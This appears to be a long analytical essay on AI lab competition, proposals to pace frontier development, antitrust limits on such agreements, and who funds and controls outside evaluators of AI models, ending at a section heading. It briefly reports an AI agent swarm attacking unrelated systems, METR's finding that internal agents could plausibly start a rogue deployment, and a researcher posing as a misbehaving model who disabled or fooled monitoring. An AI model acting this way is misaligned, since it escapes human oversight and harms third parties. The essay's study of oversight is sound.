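Economists have argued for decades over whether competition makes banks riskier. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley tried to explain why US bank failures rose in the 1980s after decades of stability. Deposit insurance lets a bank take risks with money that the insurer will repay if the bank fails. Keeley argued that banks had limited these risks because a failed bank would lose a valuable licence to earn profits in a protected market, and that they took more risks once new competition made the licence worth less.

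A hypothetical bank can take a gamble that is equally likely to earn its owners $30 million or ruin the bank. Ruin costs the owners $10 million of capital and all their future profits. If those profits are worth $5 million, the gamble gains the owners $7.5 million on average (half of 30 minus half of 15). If they are worth $50 million, it loses them $15 million on average. Keeley found that large US banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on large deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer.

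John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló derived the opposite result in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005). In their model, borrowers choose how much risk to take. A bank with few competitors charges more interest, which leaves borrowers less profit from cautious projects. They choose projects with a higher payoff and a greater chance of failure instead, so more of the bank's loans default. More competition lowers interest rates and therefore reduces defaults. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo later pointed out that lower rates also reduce the income a bank uses to absorb losses. In their 2010 model, adding banks to a very concentrated market can reduce the risk of bank failure at first, but adding more eventually increases it.

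Cross-country studies have not settled the dispute. Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006) found that, in 69 countries from 1980 to 1997, banking crises were less common where the banking system was more concentrated. But they also found more crises where governments restricted entry and competition. Boyd, De Nicoló and Jalal (2006) found that banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure, both in the United States and in a sample of 134 other countries. Berger, Klapper and Turk-Ariss (2009) found that banks with more market power in 23 developed countries made riskier loans but held enough extra capital to be safer overall.

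These findings conflict partly because concentration and competition are different things. A country may have three banks that undercut each other, or thirty that each dominate their own town. The AI industry has had both few leading suppliers and fierce price competition, so its high concentration index doesn't prove that developers have comfortable profits to protect. The application makers that buy from them may resemble Boyd and De Nicoló's borrowers. If a dominant developer raised its prices, these application makers might check their products less to save money.

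### A close race or an agreement

Two developers with half the market each have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 5,000 whether they race or cooperate. A monopolist has no race to win, but for two close rivals the size of the lead matters more than the number of companies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public and enmity is at its maximum, a leader with a capability lead of 0.1 accepts a 90% risk of disaster, while one with a lead of 0.9 accepts 10%. A close race between two teams can therefore be more dangerous than a race among ten with one far ahead.

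A few companies can escape this trap if they agree to slow down together. Agreement is easier in a small group because there are fewer parties to persuade and watch. Four developers form six pairs, while forty form 780.

Each member of a small group also has less to gain by cheating. Suppose n equal developers earn 100 a year between them while they all keep to a slower schedule. One that breaks the agreement takes the whole 100 for a year, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. If a developer values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, keeping the agreement indefinitely is worth (100/n)/(1 − δ). This is at least as good as taking 100 now when

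δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two developers will keep the agreement if they value next year's income at 50% or more of this year's. Four developers must value it at 75% or more, and forty at 97.5% or more. Economists use the same calculation to explain why price-fixing cartels tend to have few members.

Agreements to restrain AI development may be harder to sustain than agreements on prices, because a developer that cheats might stay ahead permanently. If a year's head start gave it the entire market for good, it would gain by cheating even with only one rival. An agreement would then work only if its rivals could detect a violation before the head start became decisive.

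### The proposal to pace development

Voluntary appeals have had little effect. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause some training for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement saying that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

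Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on September 12. He gave two reasons for acting. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and this had sped up progress since the summer. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

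Amodei's plan has three steps. First, frontier developers would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside staff with continuing access to internal systems. Anthropic committed to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe and have outsiders confirm it. He calls the embedded evaluators the key to verifying any such commitment, and they could help detect a company secretly racing ahead.

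*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should slow down and said his company would also admit external evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed as well. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that "Dario is right", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), which also notes that Anthropic is a major buyer of data centre capacity from Musk. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Musk later suggested that American developers and several leading Chinese ones should test each other's models before release.

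The speed of these replies fits the theory that a small group can coordinate easily. But the companies gave up little by endorsing the idea, and a slowdown would affect them unequally. The leading company might keep its lead, and smaller competitors could lose their chance to catch up. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

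A leader's self-interest doesn't make the danger less real. In the race model, when everyone's capability is public, the leader's precautions alone determine the risk, so a plan the leader rejected could not work. But self-interest is a reason to let someone other than the leader decide how long a slowdown lasts and what ends it.

### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm. But they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a court could see a joint pause as an agreement of this kind, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

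Companies that agree to pause AI development may be liable under antitrust law even if their motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevented a catastrophe, but companies would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm they caused.

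The risk depends on how companies arrange a pause. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), propose that developers test models for dangerous capabilities, pause work on any that fail and tell other developers, who pause similar work. They describe four versions:

- **Voluntary pauses.** Each developer decides for itself under public pressure. Felstead sees little legal risk because there is no agreement, but a company that pauses alone may simply fall behind.
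- **A collective agreement.** Developers promise each other to pause under set conditions. This carries the greatest legal risk.
- **A shared auditor.** One auditor tests everyone's models, and if one fails, all the developers pause. Separate contracts with the auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another's work.
- **A legal duty.** A statute requires tests and pauses. The antitrust problem largely disappears, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

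Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies' public statements of September 12 amounted to an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs say slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

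Politicians and officials have disagreed about whether to give AI companies an antitrust exemption. Senators had already tried to put a narrow one into the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on security risks in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request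 a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a planned arrangement, or ask the Federal Trade Commission for an advisory opinion. One expert thought a standard-setting organization could work within existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that suppress competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

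Developers can do much of this work without holding back a product. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources among the ways laboratories could reduce catastrophic risks, but warns that fear of antitrust action may deter even useful cooperation. Courts would normally judge such arrangements under the rule of reason if companies kept prices and release plans out of them. Three developers could therefore share the cost of a $60 million evaluator with much less legal risk than if they agreed to delay their models until it had tested them.

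## What the leading AI companies have paid for

Competition law leaves AI developers fairly free to pay for outside testing, but they run most of the tests they report themselves. A developer that releases a frontier model usually publishes a system card, a document describing what the model can do, which dangers the testers looked for and what they found. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traces every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations, and other organizations ran the remaining 166 or so.

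The same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some take money from developers whose models they help to test. The evaluators' funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and government bodies, and is significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders and recipients were paired at random.

The theory would predict a large internal share, since even a company with a small market share has reason to test its own model. But the 68% is a share of tests, not spending, so an automated quiz that takes an afternoon counts as much as an investigation that takes two months.

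The study can only trace funding that evaluators and funders disclose. If a developer pays for a test under a confidential contract, or lets an evaluator use its models for free, the evaluator may look more independent than it is. A foundation that passes on a donor's money can conceal the donor. Undisclosed small donations would make funding look more concentrated than it is. Tests that a developer commissioned but left out of its system card don't appear in the study.

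### Donors pay for much of the outside work

METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has taken no money from AI companies and can't accept gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant quantity of free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for.

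METR's first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for a joint project with the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR's own work. Other research groups depend on similar gifts. Epoch AI, for example, received $22.7 million from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026 alone.

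Companies have also pooled some money. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded that summer, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers. Part of that money came from foundations and individual donors.

Olson's condition doesn't explain these donors, who have no share of the AI market to protect. Their gifts may even reduce what companies spend, because a company gains less from funding an evaluator that somebody else already supports. But METR would turn down the companies' money, so its reliance on donors doesn't show that the companies are unwilling to pay. METR needs the companies to give it access to unreleased models and internal records, which donors can't buy.

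### Access before the summer of 2026

Some companies gave evaluators this access well before the AI incidents of summer 2026. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic had shared unredacted drafts and other material with METR.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in a trial between mid-February and mid-March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It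 also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

For the same project, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also been reading the researcher's notes, as it can read a model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore learned about weaknesses in its defences from a donor-funded organization.

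Reviewers who were given access sometimes criticized the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the claim because of other evidence, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

### The agreements of late 2026

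In his September 12 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). As Anthropic summarizes it, the pledge specifies no amount of money or level of access, so a company could keep it by hiring an auditor for a week.

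**Anthropic.** Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes assessing whether models behave as intended, testing their safeguards and deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such work. Anthropic's $1 billion is not a fee it has agreed to pay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture already helps businesses and governments use AI, so its own $1 billion looks like an investment in a new line of business.

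On October 15 Anthropic announced that METR staff had begun work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace. Anthropic also named SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, as an evaluator. Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face, the platform involved in the swarm incident that had alarmed Amodei.

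The first published result followed three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

**OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors:

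- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look for such behaviour in training, in tests and in OpenAI's internal use of its models. They will also check whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it.
- **METR** plans to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
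- **Transluce**, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it accepts no payment and that OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace. The two intend to follow this with a fuller assessment in early 2027.
- **Goodfire**, a company that analyses the computations inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. The main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers.

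Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce confirms that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Even a company with a tiny market share might buy such work, because it improves the buyer's product.

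| Developer | Evaluator | Staff | Duration | What the developer provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | 6 | Unknown | Employee-like access, equipment and workspace; no fee |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Unknown | Investment planned over five years | Employee-like access and payment; fee unknown |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | 6 | Four months | Selected access, tools and computing; fee unknown |
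| OpenAI | METR | Unknown | Unknown | Access to one training run and its records; no fee |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Unknown | Six weeks from early December | Selected access, computing, devices and workspace; no fee |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Unknown | Unknown | Access for work on model internals; fee unknown |

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI had no known agreements of this kind by the end of November, although Google and Meta gave METR access to their internal models in the spring. SpaceXAI is not on METR's list of past partners.

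### How the sums compare

Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion, the only known company figure in these agreements. Spread evenly over five years, that is $200 million a year, more than three times the budget of the hypothetical $60 million evaluator. It is also about 0.5% of Anthropic's spending on computing, which ran at about $4.5 million an hour in the third quarter of 2026.

| Item | Amount | Equivalent in Anthropic's computing |
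|---|---|---|
| One of METR's main lines of work for 2026 | about $5 million | 1 hour |
| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | more than $10 million | at least 2 hours |
| METR's part of the Audacious grant, 2024 | about $17 million | 4 hours |
| Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant to Epoch AI | $22.7 million | 5 hours |
| One year of Anthropic's expected investment in evaluation | at least $200 million | at least 44 hours |

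The first amount comes from METR (2025), which told donors that each main line of work could make excellent use of about that much.

An embedded team costs even less. If each specialist costs $500,000 a year, an invented but generous figure, six would cost $3 million, or about what Anthropic spends on computing in 40 minutes. Price is therefore a poor explanation for a large developer's refusal to admit evaluators. The bigger concern is that they might leak a secret, delay a release or publish something embarrassing. A small developer would face most of that risk too, but with fewer sales to protect.

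These comparisons leave out the companies' internal safety teams, which run most of the tests in system cards and whose cost is unknown. They are also little help in judging whether the outside work is adequate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if developers ignore their findings. The writer SE Gyges is harsher in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic at all.

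### A standards body without Meta

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to create an organization that would set rules for the whole industry. In a July 2026 essay, Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that the essay prompted talks between the three companies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

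Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight of their planned standards body, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without the government. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

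The September reports don't name a funder or say how the body would enforce its rules. It could be funded like FINRA, which charges its member firms fees. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA, and the AI companies' plan has no equivalent.

Meta's reported lobbying against the body makes more sense if Meta expected the standards to cost it money or give its competitors influence over its products. If the standards only increased public trust in AI, Meta could free-ride by saying nothing while its three competitors paid. The reported opposition is therefore a reason to doubt that the body would supply a pure public good.

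### Why these companies and why then

If companies fund oversight out of self-interest, and that interest grows with their size, the largest companies should have funded the most. Whether they did depends on how one measures size.

| Developer | Share of business use, 2025 | Computing power, end of 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | Embedded evaluators known by the end of November 2026 | Position on the standards body |
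|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 1.19 | Yes, with employee-like access | Founder |
| OpenAI | 27% | 1.74 | Yes, with narrower access | Founder |
| Google | 21% | 1.58 | None | Founder |
| Meta | 8% | 1.00 | None | Reportedly opposed |
| SpaceXAI | Unknown | 0.62 | None | Unknown |

The theory fits well when companies are ranked by share of business use, using Menlo Ventures' later estimates, but not when they are ranked by computing power, because Google DeepMind had more of it than Anthropic but no known embedded evaluators. Ranking them by wealth fits even worse. Google and Meta have more to lose in a liability case because of their large advertising businesses, but the two companies that admitted evaluators are the ones that depend most heavily on selling AI.

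Size also changes too slowly to explain the timing. Anthropic's share of business use rose during 2025, but rival chief executives endorsed a slowdown within hours of Amodei's essay. Public alarm explains the timing better. Amodei cited the swarm incident in his essay, and the form of oversight he proposed suits the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the incident, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

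But alarm can't explain the access that four companies gave METR in the spring, or Anthropic's earlier review. Nor does it explain why Anthropic acted first and gave the most access, even though the incident involved OpenAI's agents. If alarm were the only cause, the programmes would probably shrink once the news faded. An early test will be whether OpenAI goes ahead with the second Transluce assessment it plans for 2027.

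Alarm after an incident may lead only the larger companies to pay for evaluation, because they have more at stake. Suppose evaluation costs $60 million and would halve the industry's expected losses from accidents. Before an incident, companies expect losses of $200 million, so evaluation would save $100 million. A company with 40% of the market would gain $40 million, so it doesn't pay. If an incident raises expected losses to $600 million, the same company would gain $120 million, so it pays. A company with 8% of the market would gain only $24 million and still wouldn't pay.

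Companies may also supply oversight to prevent stricter laws. If so, they should offer more when legislation looks likely and less when it doesn't. The timing offers some support for this. Members of the House science committee met representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI on September 15 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of AI, and the promises and agreements came in the weeks around that meeting. Yet the three founders of the standards body had asked for federal oversight, and they continued their work after the White House order stalled. Anthropic also planned to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding. A company that wanted no regulation would be unlikely to ask for government involvement, but one that expected regulation might do so to help write it.

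A desire to avoid laws does not easily explain Meta's position. A company with only that motive should welcome a voluntary substitute, unless it feared that voluntary standards would later become compulsory.

Founders' convictions could explain why companies of similar size behave differently. A founder who believes that AI is dangerous can be expected to act before a crisis and without waiting for competitors. Anthropic did both. It invited METR's review in 2025, and Amodei committed to embedded evaluators regardless of what other companies did. Gyges, however, writes that the choice of METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR has published critical reviews, which count against that reading but don't prove conviction, since a company can also tolerate criticism to gain credibility with customers.

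Given the timing, the summer's alarm seems to have prompted the September promises. The absentees suggest that alarm was not enough by itself, and that wealth and computing power matter less than a company's dependence on selling AI or its leaders' beliefs. Anthropic's case doesn't reveal which of those two matters more, because the company has both the largest share of business use and a chief executive who campaigns for caution. Google, a more useful case, has a fifth of business use, great wealth and a leader, Hassabis, who publicly supports a slower pace, but no known embedded evaluators. His support was enough to start talks about shared standards, but apparently not to bring outsiders into Google on the terms that Anthropic accepted.

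## How paying for oversight gives control over its findings

A company that pays for or hosts an evaluator can influence the findings without asking anyone to change them. It can choose an evaluator it expects to be lenient, ask a narrow question, limit access, edit the report, end the arrangement or hire the evaluator's staff. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information, usually under contracts the public rarely sees. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which have made such agreements.

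### Choosing the evaluator

OpenAI selected its four embedded assessors, and in at least one case it also approves the individual staff. Transluce agreed that OpenAI could review its staff before the pilot and screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible before outsiders read the records of an unreleased model, but the same power would let a company keep out an investigator who had embarrassed it before. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong and who hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and it decides who qualifies.

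The choice of evaluator can bias the results even if every candidate is honest. Suppose ten honest evaluators, using different methods, would put the chance of a serious failure at between 1% and 10%. A developer that knows their methods can hire the one likely to give the lowest estimate. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors.

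OpenAI's choices don't fit that pattern well, since it picked METR weeks after METR reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire is a more awkward case, because Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor has an unusual reason to please a client that might one day buy it.

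### Setting the question

In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers often give software makers such time, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. This delay also lets a company announce the repair along with the problem.

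The November agreements are narrower in scope. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, although METR decides what to look for within that run. Apollo Research planned to look for secret misbehaviour throughout development. But Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, has since said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

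An evaluation with a narrow scope can produce a finding that is true but misleading. Suppose two of a developer's ten training runs taught a model to deceive. An evaluator who picks one run at random has a 20% chance of choosing one of those two. If the developer suspects which runs they are, it can offer one of the other eight, and the evaluator will correctly report that it found no deception. OpenAI's offer to METR looks better, because outsiders would probably have asked for the largest run anyway. But a clean result for that run would provide little evidence about the company's other models. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors examine a company's safety practices as a whole and define their own criteria.

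### Granting access and time

Transluce has six weeks of access to a few of OpenAI's models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It may also read selected internal tests and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so OpenAI risks some bad publicity if it refuses.

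Apollo Research considers the limits on its work too restrictive for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes. Researchers at Nightingale told the outlet that Apollo may be unable to reach a definite conclusion.

METR had wider access at Anthropic but few people to use it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time workers spent eleven weeks there, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. The assessment took about half a year of one person's work, which gives some support to SE Gyges's complaint that METR is too small to check Anthropic.

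Limiting an evaluator's access reduces the chance of an unfavorable finding, and readers of the final report may not notice this effect. If a model behaves deceptively in one of every 10,000 transcripts, an evaluator who examines 1,000 random transcripts has about a 10% chance of seeing an example, while one who examines 30,000 has about a 95% chance. Either evaluator could truthfully report finding no deception, but the second report would be much stronger evidence that deception is rare.

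### Editing the report

OpenAI's older contracts let it veto what outside assessors published. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts that required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. The contracts also treated the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that its summary of tests on the model GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. Because a communications team also looks after a company's image, its involvement makes it harder to believe that confidentiality and accuracy were the only concerns.

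The terms evaluators described in November 2026 are looser. They mostly let the developer remove information, but the evaluator keeps the right to say that something is missing.

| Arrangement | What the developer may hold back | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | Any publication it has not approved in writing | Only what OpenAI approves |
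| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research, November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
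| Anthropic and METR, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |

"Non-public information" covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator enters a company to learn. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes a narrower rule under which companies could redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.

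Apollo Research also accepted a restriction on publishing what it learns from conversations. For example, if an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety test, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. It calls such rights to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers them an essential part of the agreement.

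The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models could matter most, because the public can't test those models itself. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee will learn of any danger Transluce finds in an unreleased model, even if customers and competitors don't.

### Renewing the arrangement and hiring the staff

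OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline the money, and says that payment never depends on the results. That policy rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but OpenAI can still choose a different assessor next time. Transluce and OpenAI have not settled the details of their second assessment, so the current pilot is also a trial period in which OpenAI can find out how much trouble Transluce causes.

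A developer can also offer evaluators jobs. People who can evaluate a frontier model are usually qualified to help build one, and only a few companies pay the highest salaries for that work. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) cites METR's disclosures that one member of the team that assessed Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

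Research on credit rating agencies suggests that evaluators may favor companies they hope to work for. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before moving, the analysts gave their future employers higher ratings than other agencies' assessments would have predicted. But *The Job Rating Game* (Elisabeth Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, so the hope of a job could also encourage good work. An evaluator hoping to join an AI developer has reason to look both skilled and agreeable, which may be hard to do while writing a harsh report on that developer.

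### Why three clients are worse than thirty

An evaluator that cares only about its income will report bad news if

R > p × L,

where R is the value of the reputation it would put at risk by hiding the news, p is the chance that the client drops it for reporting, and L is the income it would then lose.

Suppose a client would drop the evaluator in the earlier example, which needs $60 million a year, after half of all critical reports, and each cover-up has a 10% chance of becoming public and costing the evaluator the whole $60 million. A cover-up then costs it $6 million on average. With three equal clients, each pays $20 million, so a critical report costs the evaluator $10 million on average, and it stays silent. With thirty equal clients, each pays $2 million, so a critical report costs $1 million on average, and the evaluator publishes it.

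In general, let B be the evaluator's total income, n the number of equal clients and q the chance that a cover-up becomes public. The evaluator reports if

qB > pB/n, which is the same as n > p/q.

The size of the budget cancels out, so doubling every client's fee would not make the evaluator more willing to criticize them. If all clients pay the same fee, the evaluator needs more than 0.5/0.1 = 5 of them to afford to criticize any one. If their payments are unequal, it can afford to criticize any client that supplies less than q/p, or 20%, of its income. An evaluator with thirty clients, one of which supplies half its income, could report freely on the other 29 but would stay silent about the largest client, which is probably also the developer with the most capable models.

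A higher chance of exposure can have the same effect as more clients. If 20% of cover-ups became public, the evaluator's reputation would be worth $12 million, and it would report bad news even with only three clients. But redactions make exposure less likely, because outsiders can't compare the conclusion with the evidence. If only 1% of cover-ups became public, reputation would be worth $0.6 million, and even the evaluator with thirty clients would stay silent.

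Having many clients helps an auditor only if they decide separately whether to leave. If all thirty would leave together after a critical report on one of them, the expected loss would be $30 million, the same as with three clients. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that would certify auditors, so an auditor could lose several clients at once because of a single decision by that body.

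The condition does not account for conscience. Evaluators who would rather shut down than conceal a danger will report it whatever the numbers are. Others may never face that choice, because they can call a risk "moderate" instead of "serious" and nobody could prove it was a cover-up.

### Evaluators that take no fee

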